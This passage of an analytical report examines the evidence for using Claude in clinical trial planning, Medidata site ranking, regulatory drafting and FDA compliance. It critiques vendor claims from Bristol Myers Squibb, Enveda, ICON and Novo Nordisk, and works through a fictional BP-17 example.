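The model's mistakes on the statistical plans were more serious. In one cancer trial, it said an independent committee would judge whether tumours had shrunk. That was true in an outdated version of the plan, but in a later version the investigators would judge this. In an HIV vaccine trial, it reported a two-sided test where the plan specified a one-sided one. A tired human reviewer might make either mistake. Users can easily prevent the first by removing old versions before uploading the files.

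The researchers also had two AI models grade the reviews. GPT-4o gave its own work 95% for clinical interpretability, while xAI's Grok gave the same work 53.3%, so studies that rely on a single AI grader, especially one grading itself, deserve some suspicion. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026) used GPT-4o both to check a tuberculosis protocol against FDA statistical guidance and to do the automatic scoring. Two of the researchers checked the comments themselves and found them consistent with the guidance, which is reassuring, but they tested only one protocol.

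Shin and colleagues wanted to include protocols that regulators had at first rejected, but those are confidential. Their 15 trials had all gone ahead, so the study couldn't test a reviewer's most useful skill, spotting a serious flaw before the trial starts. A sponsor could test this cheaply by taking an approved protocol, adding ten realistic errors, such as a final visit that comes before the primary endpoint is due, and counting how many Claude finds and how many false alarms it raises.

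### Bristol Myers Squibb's one-prompt analysis

The most prominent recent claim about trial planning comes from the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, one of the six partners in Anthropic's October 2026 progress report on drug development. The company had already agreed to use Claude across much of its business, including clinical development and manufacturing, according to BioSpace.

Michael Pourdehnad, who leads early clinical development for blood cancers and cell therapy at the company, said his team uses Claude to analyse its own data, plan studies and estimate their chances of success. From a single prompt, Claude produced a complete first analysis that helped the team compare development options. He said this would normally take people days, in a statement 龙 reports in Chinese. The two companies plan to expand the work in 2027 and study whether AI can improve success rates in early development.

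The claim is believable, since current models can quickly collect and arrange data from many sources. But it describes one analysis and leaves out how long the team spent checking that analysis, whether it contained errors, and whether it changed any decision. A page title on Udinmwen's report describes a "Big Pharma giant" as relying on Claude to predict whether trials will succeed, but Pourdehnad spoke only of Claude helping with the assessment.

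A controlled test of the time saved would be fairly simple. The company could randomly assign 40 real planning questions, half to teams with Claude and half to similar teams without it. Both groups would need the same data, and the measured time would have to include checking the analysis. Experts who didn't know which teams had used Claude would then grade the results for errors, missing options and the quality of the recommendation. The grading would show the company if, for example, Claude's teams finished in a day instead of four but missed an important safety problem twice as often.

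Testing the forecasts would take years. The company would have to record Claude's estimate for each drug before the trial began, along with its own experts' estimate, and wait for the result. A standard measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability of success, and o is 1 if the trial succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the trial succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, so lower scores are better. About a third of drugs get past Phase 2, so always predicting one in three would score about 0.22 on average. Claude's forecasts would have to beat both that score and the company's experts to be useful.

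Finished trials would give a faster answer, but Claude's training data may include their results. The company could avoid this by using trials whose results came out after the model's training ended, or its own unpublished trials. In a live test, if managers cancel the drugs that Claude rates poorly, nobody will learn whether the low forecasts were right. The company would have to withhold the forecasts from the people who decide which drugs go ahead, at least until the test was over.

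## Choosing trial sites and tracking enrolment with Medidata

After writing a protocol, a sponsor has to find hospitals and clinics with enough suitable patients. Medidata sells software that sites use to record trial data, so it has records of how quickly each site enrolled patients. Its connector lets Claude use those records to suggest sites for a new trial.

### Why enrolment takes so long

Sponsors now spread their trials over more sites. CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), a set of slides from an industry meeting, includes figures from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The average pivotal Phase 3 trial, the kind a sponsor relies on for approval, used 65 sites in 2015 and 106 in 2025. The average number of patients rose more slowly, from 597 to 737, so each site now contributes about seven patients instead of nine. The sponsor still has to sign a contract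 with every site and train its staff.

Many volunteers don't qualify. In later-stage trials for disorders of the brain and nervous system, sites enrolled about one in four of the people they screened in 2019, but only about one in six in 2023. Opening a site is also slow. Start-up took five to six months on average, and 11% of sites never became active, according to CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD Survey Finds Study Startup Cycles Remain Inefficient for New Sites* (2018). In a survey in Site Solutions Summit's *Site Landscape* (2025), 49% of sites named sponsor-driven causes as the main source of delay, and choosing better sites won't fix those.

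Sponsors traditionally choose sites that have already run trials in the same disease, according to Medidata's *How Predictive Site Ranking Enhances Clinical Trial Planning* (2023). Medidata criticises this method and sells an alternative to it, but enrolment results do leave room for improvement. Getz's *Enrollment Performance* (2012) reported that, of nearly 16,000 sites in 151 trials, about 11% enrolled nobody and another 37% enrolled fewer patients than planned.

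### Where the 80% figure comes from

Anthropic's Pip White said that enrolment causes delays in up to 80% of trials, but gave no source. Medidata's *A Top 10 Pharma Company Doubles High-Performing Site Count* (2022) states that 80% of trials miss their enrolment timelines, citing an article on the trade website Clinical Trials Arena, *Today nearly 80% of clinical trials fail to meet their enrolment timelines*. That article dates from about 2012 and offers no evidence for its headline.

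Researchers have repeated the figure as well. Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *Online Patient Recruitment in Clinical Trials*, took it from a 2015 article rather than measuring it. Harris (2026), in *If Everyone Claims to Accelerate Clinical Trials*, raised it to 80–85% and credited Tufts.

Tufts' own studies found much lower rates. In Getz's 151 trials, 53% ran past their planned enrolment timeline, and one in six took more than twice as long as planned. Tufts CSDD's *Drug Developers Are Making Strides in Streamlining Patient Recruitment and Retention* (2020) reported that 77% of trials finished enrolling on time or early, so 23% finished late. A third study, *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024), found that most trials enrolled more patients than planned and that timelines were shorter than expected.

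The two later studies probably make the industry look better than it is. The 2020 results came from 87 trials run by four large drug companies and one contract research organisation, according to CenterWatch's *Recruitment Rates Rising, but Retention Rates Fall, According to New Study*. For the third round, 17 mostly large companies each supplied five to ten trials, and Applied Clinical Trials' *An Examination of the Use of Patient Recruitment and Retention Tactics* (2024) notes that only trials that had completed enrolment qualified. That rule excludes trials that sponsors abandoned for lack of patients, which make up 6% to 29% of all trials according to *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019*. A company can also meet more of its deadlines by setting later ones.

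Some figures do come close to 80%, but they count delays from every cause, not just recruitment. *Analysis of Rates of Completion, Delays, and Participant Recruitment* found that only 20% of 2,542 surgical trials finished within their planned time, and most of those trials had no industry sponsor. In *Success and failure factors of patient recruitment for industry-sponsored clinical trials*, a study of 34 trials in the Nordic countries, 13 were late, and interviewees blamed recruitment for nine of them. Bain's *Clinical trials face persistent challenges and new opportunities* reports that 54% of trials are at least 20% behind schedule for any reason, up from 44% before 2020.

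White's figure is therefore weak. The studies that measured enrolment delays in company trials found them in roughly a quarter to a half of trials. That is still a serious problem, and the true rate may be somewhat higher because of the abandoned trials.

### Medidata's records and its ranking model

Medidata belongs to the French software company Dassault Systèmes. Its best-known product, Rave EDC, gives site staff electronic forms for entering each patient's data. The software records the time of each entry, so Medidata can work out when a site enrolled its first patient and how quickly it enrolled the others. Medidata reports more than 42,000 trials and 13 million patients over 25 years in *Accelerating Life Sciences with Human-centric AI*, its page on the link with Claude.

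Medidata ranks each site against the others in the same trial rather than by raw patient numbers, because some trials are much harder to fill than others. A hospital that found four patients for a difficult cancer trial in which most sites found one gets a higher percentile than a clinic that found 20 for a flu vaccine trial in which most found 40.

According to Medidata's 2023 account, its predictions use information about a site's history, such as its enrolment rate, the number of trials it has completed, and the time it took to open and to enrol a first patient. They also use information about the site's surroundings, including the country, the population density and the number of trials already running at the site. At that time Medidata had models for 127 diseases or conditions, trained on data from more than 30,000 sites.

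Medidata discloses much less about how well the models work. It claims greater accuracy than traditional methods alone, but its account includes no error rate, no results by disease and no description of a test on trials the models hadn't seen. In the 2022 case study, a large drug company had 99 sites in its top tier for one disease. With Medidata's data, it added 31 sites it had never worked with and promoted 104 it had rated lower, for a total of 234. Medidata doesn't report whether the new and promoted sites then enrolled patients any faster, so the case study shows that the two rating methods disagreed but not which one was right.

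Medidata could test its rankings convincingly by saving them before new trials enrol, then comparing them with each site's actual enrolment. The rankings would also need to beat a simple rule, such as ranking sites by their enrolment in their last trial. Medidata has the data to do this for hundreds of trials, and customers could reasonably ask for the results before they buy.

### The connector's three tools

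*Medidata*, the connector's page in Anthropic's directory, lists three read-only tools. Scripps AI Enablement's *Medidata Connector* describes their inputs and outputs.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_support_documentation` | A question about a Medidata product | Passages from Medidata's help pages | An iMedidata account (Medidata's user login) |
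| `get_ranked_sites` | Trial phase, disease and other study criteria | Sites with the best predicted enrolment, their addresses, those in the top percentiles, and those in chosen countries | An Intelligent Trials subscription |
| `get_supported_disease_areas` | Probably nothing | Judging by its name, the diseases that the ranking covers | Probably the same subscription |

The connector is free to install, but a Claude subscription doesn't include access to the rankings. In its January announcement, Anthropic limited access to "enabled" customers of Study Feasibility. The directory page refers instead to Intelligent Trials, which includes Study Feasibility as a module, so the two descriptions are compatible. A sponsor should still ask Medidata whether its contract covers use through Claude.

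Without that subscription, the connector is mostly useful for getting help with Medidata's software. For example, a data manager could ask how to set up a form in Rave EDC and have Claude compare the answer with their own company's procedures.

### A request for Alzheimer's sites

Suppose a team needs 300 people with early Alzheimer's disease for a Phase 2 trial in the United States, Spain and Japan. Each participant must have a tau PET scan, which shows a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. The team gives Claude these details and asks for the best sites in each country.

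Claude can first check that the ranking covers Alzheimer's disease, then call `get_ranked_sites` with the phase, disease and criteria. Medidata returns the ranked sites, and Claude sorts them by country. In a demonstration video on Medidata's page, a fictional planner called Indu makes a similar request. Claude then answers two follow-up questions, identifying countries where sites may compete for the same patients, and sites that have a tau PET scanner or can use a partner's.

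The answer about scanners needs checking. Scripps AI Enablement doesn't list equipment among the tool's outputs, and Medidata doesn't explain where Claude got the scanner information shown in the video. A hospital may own a PET scanner but have no supply of the radioactive tracer for tau, so someone should call each site on the shortlist.

The team also has to decide how many sites to open, and a ranking alone can't settle that. A site can be in the top 10% and still enrol very few people if the disease is hard to recruit for. Suppose earlier trials suggest that a working site enrols one patient every two months, and the team wants to finish enrolling in a year:

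300 patients / (0.5 per month × 12 months) = 50 sites

This assumes that every site opens on the first day and finds patients. If the sites open at a steady pace over the first six months, each has an average of nine months to recruit, and the trial needs 67 sites. If 11% of sites enrol nobody, as in Getz's data, the team has to open 75 to get 67 that enrol patients. If 16% of the people screened can join, the sites will have to screen about 1,900 people, each of whom may need an expensive scan.

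Good sites may also turn down a trial. In the 2025 site survey, 24% reported doing so because of complexity and 21% because of budget disagreements. It makes sense to ask Claude for more sites than the trial needs and keep a few in reserve.

### Where a ranking can mislead

A ranking based on past enrolment tends to favour sites with long records. A new clinic may have plenty of patients but has no enrolment history for the model to use, and Medidata doesn't explain how it scores one. If sponsors choose only from the top of the list, the clinic can't build a record. The 31 sites added in Medidata's case study were new to the drug company but already in Medidata's data, so they don't solve this problem.

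The same problem is worse in rare diseases. About 41% of drugs in development in 2025 were for rare diseases, up from 14% in 2010, according to CTTI's slides. A site's entire record in such a disease might be two patients in one trial, which is too little to separate skill from luck. If Medidata has no model for the disease, Claude might offer a ranking for a related one. An expert in childhood muscle disease could then rank below a large hospital that mostly treats adults. Patient organisations and specialists often know where the patients are, so the sponsor should ask them first.

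A highly ranked site may still enrol few patients for a trial if it is running competing ones. If a memory clinic sees 12 suitable patients a year and runs three similar trials, each might get four. Laurie Ryan of the US National Institute on Aging described this competition in Alzheimer's research in the 2012 Clinical Trials Arena article. Medidata accounts for how busy a site is, but its records may miss trials that use another company's software. Searching the public registry for trials recruiting in the same city can fill some of that gap. The ranking could also make competition worse, because two sponsors that ask for the best Alzheimer's sites in Spain will probably get similar lists.

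Patients who live far from trial sites can also lose out, because sites recruit mainly from nearby, as Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues note. Clinical Trials Arena's *The unsustainability of clinical trials and need for transformative change* describes large stretches of the United States where no trials are recruiting, and cites an estimate that people in farming counties are likely to travel more than 60 miles to join one. A model that learns from past enrolment will tend to send new trials to the same cities. Choosing sites for speed can also favour some countries over others. Hernandez and Sullenger (2025) report in *State of Clinical Trials* that North America had the most sites in one set of cardiovascular trials but the lowest median enrolment, at eight patients per site. A sponsor that wants a broader mix of patients can first decide how many sites to open in each region, then use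 the ranking to choose sites within each region.

### Anthropic's promise to track enrolment

In January, Anthropic wrote that Claude could use Medidata's data to track enrolment and site performance and "surface issues before they begin to affect a trial's timeline". None of the connector's three tools does this, so a sponsor can't use them to check how many patients a site enrolled last week. In May 2026 the directory page listed only site ranking and help with documentation, and in mid-November it still listed the same three tools.

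Medidata suggests using the ranking to find replacement sites for a trial that has fallen behind, or to choose reserve sites in advance so that they can open quickly. To notice delays, a team could export its enrolment figures from Medidata and upload them to Claude, which could compare them with the plan and write a weekly summary. This works without the connector, but the information is only as recent as the last export.

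Spotting a real problem early is also hard. In the Alzheimer's example, each working site should enrol one patient every two months. If patients arrive at random, a site performing as expected has a 22% chance of enrolling nobody in three months. Across 67 such sites, about 15 would enrol nobody in a given quarter by chance. If Claude raised an alarm about each of them, the team would soon start ignoring the alarms.

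The total across all 67 sites is much more informative. It should be about 100 patients a quarter, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 20. If only 70 joined, something would almost certainly be wrong. A useful monitoring tool would therefore combine results across sites and look at other signs, such as how many people each site has screened. A site that has screened 20 people and enrolled none may have a problem with the entry criteria, while one that has screened nobody may not have started looking for patients.

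### The agreement with ICON

The contract research organisation ICON plans to build the kind of monitoring that the Medidata connector lacks. ICON (2026) announced its multi-year agreement with Anthropic on 28 July. It covers four additions to Orbis, ICON's AI platform:

- Claude will support OneSearch and OnePlan, ICON's tools for choosing sites and planning studies.
- Orbis will detect enrolment risks and other warning signs in active trials in real time.
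- ICON will use AI to compare possible protocol designs, with the aim of reducing amendments and starting trials sooner.
- ICON's clients will be able to get its insights directly in Claude.

ICON is in a good position to try this because it runs the trials and can act on a warning. It also has plenty of data. Medidata has supported more than 1,700 of its studies, and before the agreement OneSearch combined ICON's own data on site performance with industry data, according to Enterprise Ireland, the Irish government's agency for exporters. A fair test would therefore compare the new version with the old OneSearch, not with a planner who has no data.

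The Next Web summarised the agreement as deploying Claude across 40,200 staff, ICON's entire workforce. ICON itself describes a narrower plan, a "targeted, role-based rollout" with Claude Code for software developers, Claude for office-based teams and Claude Science for scientific and clinical teams. The company didn't say how many employees would get access.

The Next Web reported that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The announcement describes plans but no results, and it leaves out when the four additions will be ready, which trials will use them first, and how ICON will measure success. The most useful results on the enrolment warnings would be how many weeks before a missed target they appeared, how many were false alarms, and whether the trials that received them finished enrolling sooner than similar trials that didn't.

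## Drafting and checking regulatory documents

Sponsors write to regulators throughout a drug's development, and much of what they send repeats results from other documents. An IND often includes 50 to 70 separate reports on laboratory and animal studies, according to *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025). In the two applications the paper examined, a single report typically ran from 50 to several hundred pages.

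### What a submission contains

Sponsors usually arrange this material in an international format called the Common Technical Document, which has five modules. Module 1 contains forms and other documents specific to one country or region. Module 2 summarises Modules 3 to 5. Module 3 explains how the company makes and tests the drug, Module 4 contains the laboratory and animal study reports, and Module 5 contains the clinical study reports.

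The same result can therefore appear several times. A toxicity finding in a Module 4 report also goes into a Module 2 summary and probably into the investigator's brochure. SCGE's *CTD Section 1.14.4.1 Report*, a reference page from a gene-editing research programme, describes the brochure as a document for the doctors who run the trial, covering the drug, earlier results and possible risks. Someone can introduce a mistake each time they copy a result.

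| Document | Mostly restated data | Parts that need more judgement |
|---|---|---|
| IND | Summaries of animal studies, description of the drug | The first dose in people, and whether an animal finding matters for them |
| Investigator's brochure | Earlier results and known side effects | Which risks doctors should watch for |
| Clinical study report | Who took part, results, side effects | What the results mean, and how much missing data could change them |
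| Manufacturing records | Quantities, temperatures, times and signatures for each batch | Whether a departure from the instructions affected the drug |
| Reply to an agency's question | Figures the agency asked for | Why the sponsor's decision was reasonable, and what it will do next |

Manufacturing records differ from the others because factory staff fill them in during production, often by hand. Companies keep most of them for inspectors and describe the manufacturing process more briefly in Module 3.

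A language model should be most useful for the restated data, where a person can look up the right answer. But a summary of 60 reports leaves out nearly everything in them, and deciding what to keep also takes judgement.

### Gaps, replies and guidance

In January, Anthropic named three regulatory uses: finding gaps, drafting replies to agencies and navigating FDA guidelines. None came with a dedicated skill or connector. The example of BP-17, the fictional blood-pressure tablet, shows what each use involves.

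BP-17's sponsor could look for gaps by giving Claude its updated IND, the animal study reports and the relevant guidance. Under ICH guidance, animal safety studies for a 12-week trial should generally last at least 12 weeks. If the longest rat study in the file lasted four weeks, Claude should flag the gap and cite both the study and the guidance. Someone then has to find out whether the longer study is missing or just wasn't uploaded. Claude can also check the file only against requirements it knows about, so a short list of gaps doesn't prove the file is complete.

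Replies to regulators need more background. Suppose the FDA asks why the sponsor chose a top dose of 40 mg when rats on the highest dose had liver damage. Claude would need the agency's exact question, the rat report, the liver tests from Phase 1, and earlier letters, so that the sponsor doesn't contradict itself. It could then draft a reply with a source for every figure. A toxicologist should check the reasoning, and a regulatory manager should check what the letter promises. For example, Claude might offer monthly liver tests because they sound reassuring, and every trial site would then have to carry them out. Eser and colleagues suggest that AI drafting could extend to regulatory responses, but they didn't test it.

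Claude can answer questions about guidance by searching a long document and quoting the relevant passage. Supplying the current version is safer than relying on the model's memory, which may confuse a draft with the final text. A person should read the surrounding paragraphs for exceptions and check the document's date. This use probably saves the most time at a small company without a regulatory specialist, but a wrong answer is also most likely to go unnoticed there.

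### Enveda's test on manufacturing records

The best evidence on finding gaps comes from Enveda, a biotechnology company and one of the six partners in Anthropic's October 2026 progress report. Its manufacturing chemists used to spend up to 75% of their working time on documents, according to 龙. Enveda built a program called the CMC Document Processor, which gives Claude copies of manufacturing documents and flags possible problems for staff to check. CMC stands for chemistry, manufacturing and controls, the industry's name for this part of drug development. Enveda has put an example on GitHub for other drug developers to reuse.

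Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) gives the most detail on the test. Enveda used 1,061 pages of records from the production of a drug for Phase 2. Four of its reviewers and some outside consultants checked the pages and found 11 issues that needed action. The program found all 11 and flagged seven more they had missed. One run took just under three hours, including the time staff spent judging the flags, compared with almost 26 hours for the four reviewers.

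The results are impressive, but the program found the 11 issues "across multiple runs", while the three hours and the seven extra issues come from one timed run. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a single run may have missed some of the 11. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of catching any given issue, and the runs are independent. One run would find all 11 only 9% of the time:

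0.8¹¹ = 0.09

The probability that three runs would all miss a given issue is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so together they would find all 11 issues about 92% of the time. Several runs may be much better than one, but staff would have more flags to judge, and the three-hour figure doesn't include that extra time.

A member of Enveda's quality team decided which findings counted by asking whether an auditor would be expected to raise them. The standard is sensible, but the judge worked for the company that had built the program. Enveda considered the seven extra issues relevant enough to resolve with the manufacturer, which suggests they were real. It is less clear how serious they were. Dan Wee, Enveda's chief execution officer, called them "major findings" at a conference in November, but the written account describes them only as relevant. If all seven were genuine, the human reviewers had found at most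 11 of 18 issues, or 61%.

The number of false alarms is the most important missing figure. Many could come from information that looks absent on one page because someone recorded it on another. At three minutes per flag, staff could judge 60 flags in the reported three hours, so there could have been about 40 false alarms, or none. Forty would still be tolerable if the program saved 23 hours and staff kept taking the flags seriously.

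The sample was also small. Even if the program had found all 11 issues in one run, its true detection rate could be as low as 76%, by the usual 95% standard. The uncertainty is greater still because all the pages came from one set of records. Another manufacturer may use different forms or have staff with worse handwriting. The program misread one handwritten note in this test, though it flagged the note for someone to verify.

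It's also unclear how carefully the reviewers read. Twenty-six hours works out to about 90 seconds a page if the four of them divided the records, but only 22 seconds if each read everything. A fast review would make the time saved look smaller and the seven extra issues less surprising. A company repeating the test could use records from several manufacturers, add deliberate errors, and report the flags from every run.

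Enveda gave Claude read-only copies so it couldn't change the originals, and Enveda's staff still decide whether a record is ready to use. This seems right to me, because nobody knows Claude's error rate on this work yet.

### Drafts in hours instead of months

Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, compared with about three months for people, according to 龙. Three months of full-time work would be about 500 hours, which is a lot for one document, so the figure probably includes time spent waiting for data and colleagues' comments. If so, the comparison is between producing a draft and finishing a document, and the saving in actual work is smaller than it looks.

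Health Data Management reports that Enveda's reviewers also found a unit-conversion error in an AI-drafted investigator's brochure and corrected it before sending the brochure to the FDA. Such errors can be dangerous. For example, writing milligrams instead of micrograms makes a dose a thousand times larger.

Eser and colleagues, who work for the drug maker Takeda and for Weave, tested drafting in more detail. They used AutoIND, a drafting system that Weave sells, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, rather than on Claude. AutoIND wrote the Module 2 summaries of pharmacology (what a drug does to the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and removes it) and toxicology for two INDs that the FDA had already cleared. A writer and an engineer first adjusted the instructions using five reports from each IND, then left those reports out of the quality assessment.

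| | First IND (2021) | Second IND (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | 61 reports, 18,870 pages | 58 reports, 11,425 pages |
| Estimated time to draft by hand | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |
| Measured time with AutoIND | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.6% | 77.9% |
| Completeness of the toxicology summary | 32% | 59% |
| Emphasis in the toxicology summary | 6.7% | 37% |

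The time saved is about 97%, but only the AutoIND times were measured. Takeda's experienced writers estimated the 100 hours, and the estimate is the same for both INDs even though one had 65% more pages to summarise. The study also covers only the first draft. If an AI draft took 40 hours longer to edit than a human one, the saving would fall from about 96 hours to about 56, which would still be well worth having.

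An experienced regulatory writer scored AutoIND's drafts from 0 to 3 on many detailed criteria. Correctness scored above 89% in every section. The larger problem was the selection of content. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones and included recipes for buffer solutions and lists of equipment, yet 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design. In toxicology, long descriptions of methods often obscured the important findings.

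Some of the errors were more serious than the scores suggest. AutoIND gave the onset of an effect as 11 hours instead of seven, reported an increase where the source had a decrease, and described links between dose and effect that didn't exist. It also assigned a "no observed adverse effect level" to laboratory experiments on cells or tissue. This is the highest dose at which researchers see no harm, normally in animals, and sponsors use it to help choose a safe first dose for people.

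Eser and colleagues report no critical regulatory errors, but their definition of a critical error includes assigning that level incorrectly and leaving out the mandatory check that animals received the intended concentration of the drug. AutoIND assigned the level incorrectly, and it left out the check every time. Eser and colleagues may have judged that these cases wouldn't mislead a regulator, but they don't explain this, so their claim deserves little weight.

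They also conclude from the overall scores that 10% to 25% of the text needed revision, but a quality score doesn't measure how much of the text needs work. In the same study, 70% to 80% of cases needed cutting and 60% to 70% needed reorganising.

Relying on one assessor makes the scores less certain, especially for clarity and emphasis, where two good writers could easily disagree. Nobody scored the original human-written summaries, so we can't tell whether 70% is far below a normal first draft or close to it. A blind comparison with several assessors would settle both points. Newer models would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo, but the study can't show by how much.

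### Tracing a sentence back to its table

Checking numbers is tedious but fairly simple. Suppose BP-17's trial has finished, and the statisticians have produced this table for the clinical study report:

| Systolic blood pressure at week 12 | BP-17 | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with a reading | 86 | 84 |
| Average change since the start | −9.1 mmHg | −4.9 mmHg |
| Standard deviation of the change | 10.4 mmHg | 10.1 mmHg |
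| Difference from placebo (95% confidence interval) | −4.2 mmHg (−7.3 to −1.1) | |

The confidence interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Claude then drafts this sentence:

*After 12 weeks, BP-17 lowered systolic blood pressure by 9.1 mmHg more than placebo (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 7.3), and 58% of participants reached their target pressure.*

The reviewer splits the sentence into separate claims and looks for the cell that supports each one.

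| Claim | What the table shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reading was at 12 weeks | Week 12 | Correct |
| BP-17 beat placebo by 9.1 mmHg | A difference of 4.2 mmHg | Wrong |
| The interval was 1.1 to 7.3 | −7.3 to −1.1, where a minus sign means a larger fall with BP-17 | Correct |
| 58% reached their target | Nothing | Find the source or delete the claim |

The 9.1 comes from the table but is in the wrong place. It is the total fall in the BP-17 group, which includes the 4.9 mmHg fall also seen with placebo. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the table would miss the error, so the reviewer has to compare the labels as well as the numbers. Here, the reviewer could also notice that 9.1 lies outside the confidence interval given with it.

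Claude may have invented the 58%, or it may have taken the figure from another table that it didn't cite. If no table supports the figure, the reviewer must remove it, even if it sounds plausible.

The reviewer can also check the table's own arithmetic. The difference is 9.1 − 4.9 = 4.2, and its standard error is:

√(10.4²/86 + 10.1²/84) = 1.57

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 1.1 to 7.3, which matches.

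Software can do much of this work. Claude could label every number in its draft with the table, row and column it came from, and a conventional program could compare each number with that cell. Having the program insert the numbers itself would be safer still. A person would then concentrate on the words around the numbers, since a draft can give the right figure but say "increased" instead of "decreased".

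Tracing statements in the draft back to the tables can't reveal an omission. If seven people fainted on BP-17 and one on placebo, a draft that left this out could still pass every such check. The reviewer also has to start from the tables and check whether each important result appears in the text. Judging by the AutoIND study, this second check may well reveal the more serious problems.

### Novo Nordisk and Bristol Myers Squibb

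The drug maker Novo Nordisk is Anthropic's main example of faster clinical study reports. Anthropic's 2026 sales guide, which gave the figure of 2.3 reports a year for each writer, links to a customer story on the company's own website. *발견에서 실제 적용까지*, a Korean version of Anthropic's life sciences page, promotes the same story under the title "Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude". The story is first-hand, but it is also advertising, and it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be.

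Any such claim also needs a clear end point. At 2.3 reports a year, a writer finishes one about every 23 weeks. That includes drafting, waiting for the statisticians' tables, collecting comments from doctors, checking figures and getting approval. If drafting takes a third of the time, an instant draft would still leave about 15 weeks. A company could truthfully report that drafting fell from weeks to minutes while the finished report arrived only a third sooner. To save more time, it would have to speed up the reviews too, for example by giving reviewers a draft with every number already traced to its source.

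Novo Nordisk expanded its work with Anthropic on 16 September 2026. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the companies will first test Claude Science on selected research and development tasks, and that Novo will also use Anthropic's models to develop software. Novo disclosed no financial terms. The selected tasks could include study reports, but pharmaphorum's *Novo taps Anthropic's Claude AI for drug discovery* (2026) presents the agreement mainly as an addition to Novo's discovery tools. The agreement suggests that Novo is satisfied with Claude, though it doesn't confirm the earlier claims about documents.

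Bristol Myers Squibb announced a much wider deployment in May 2026, covering more than 30,000 employees. Drug Discovery News' *BMS teams up with Anthropic to power drug discovery with AI* lists research, clinical development, manufacturing, commercial and corporate departments. Clinical development and manufacturing staff produce many of the documents that regulators read, so the company could learn a lot about Claude's value for this work. It could compare how long it takes to get from final results tables to an approved study report, and how many errors its quality reviewers find, before and after the deployment. Those comparisons would be more useful than the number of employees with access, which is weak evidence on its own.

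## What regulators require, and the FDA's own use of Claude

Sponsors can use Claude to prepare a submission, and what they have to prove about Claude depends mainly on how they use its output. They have almost nothing to prove if they use it to tidy a paragraph, but if they use it to decide which patients had a serious side effect, they should be ready to show regulators how often it gets that wrong.

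### The rules in late 2026

| Document | Status | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI in drug decisions | A draft since January 2025 | Seven steps for showing that a model's output is credible |
| Joint FDA and European principles | Public since 14 January 2026; not formal guidance | Ten broad principles of good practice |
| ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice | In effect in the EU since July 2025; FDA guidance since September 2025 | Sponsors must oversee contractors and validate the software they use in trials |
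| 21 CFR Part 11, the US regulation on electronic records and signatures | Binding since 1997 | Validation, records of every change, and signatures |

Of these, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI in the most detail. The health department's guidance database still lists it as a draft, and the FDA doesn't seem to have issued a final version. Even a final version wouldn't be legally binding, so a sponsor could use another method if it could justify the choice.

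The draft covers AI that produces information to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes AI that only makes work more efficient, such as by drafting a submission, provided the AI does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

The joint principles are much vaguer. The first four, as listed in Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*, are human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to standards, and a clear context of use. These are uncontroversial, but a sponsor can't tell from "a risk-based approach" how many errors are acceptable. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, treats the principles as a sign of guidance to come, which is probably their main value.

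Most uses of AI in drug development will not be subject to the strict requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI law, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). Drug factories may face tighter limits. A July 2025 draft of new EU manufacturing rules, known as Annex 22, would bar companies from using language models for critical tasks and require qualified staff to check the output in less critical ones. Enveda's record checker would fit that draft better as an aid to human reviewers than as a replacement for them.

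### When Claude only drafts

Suppose Claude writes the first draft of the clinical study report for BP-17, the fictional blood-pressure tablet, and medical writers check every figure against the statisticians' tables. The FDA's draft guidance wouldn't require the sponsor to test Claude first. Similarly, the agency wrote in its 2003 guidance on Part 11 that validation would not be important for a word processor used only to write standard procedures.

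The finished report, by contrast, is a record the sponsor submits, so the sponsor has to control who can change it and be able to show who approved it.

The exclusion does not cover a drafting tool that affects patient safety. A tool would do that if a sponsor chose the first dose in people based on a mistake like AutoIND's wrongly assigned "no observed adverse effect level". A sponsor can therefore count on the exclusion only if people check the content, particularly anything that influences a dose.

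The table applies the draft guidance to uses of Claude from earlier sections. The FDA hasn't ruled on any of them, so the last column is a judgement.

| Use | Probably covered by the draft guidance? |
|---|---|
| Ranking drug targets | No, because this is discovery |
| Choosing trial sites with Medidata's data | No, unless the choice affects the reliability of the results |
| Drafting a protocol | No, if experts check the dose, entry criteria and statistics |
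| Flagging gaps in manufacturing records | No, if staff still review all the records; yes, if the flags replace their review |
| Deciding which events count as side effects | Yes |

### When Claude's output is evidence

Now suppose BP-17's sponsor wants to know whether the tablet makes people faint. Doctors at the sites have written thousands of free-text notes. Claude reads them all and picks out the ones that describe a faint, and the count goes into the safety results. The draft covers this use, so the sponsor would follow the draft's seven steps.

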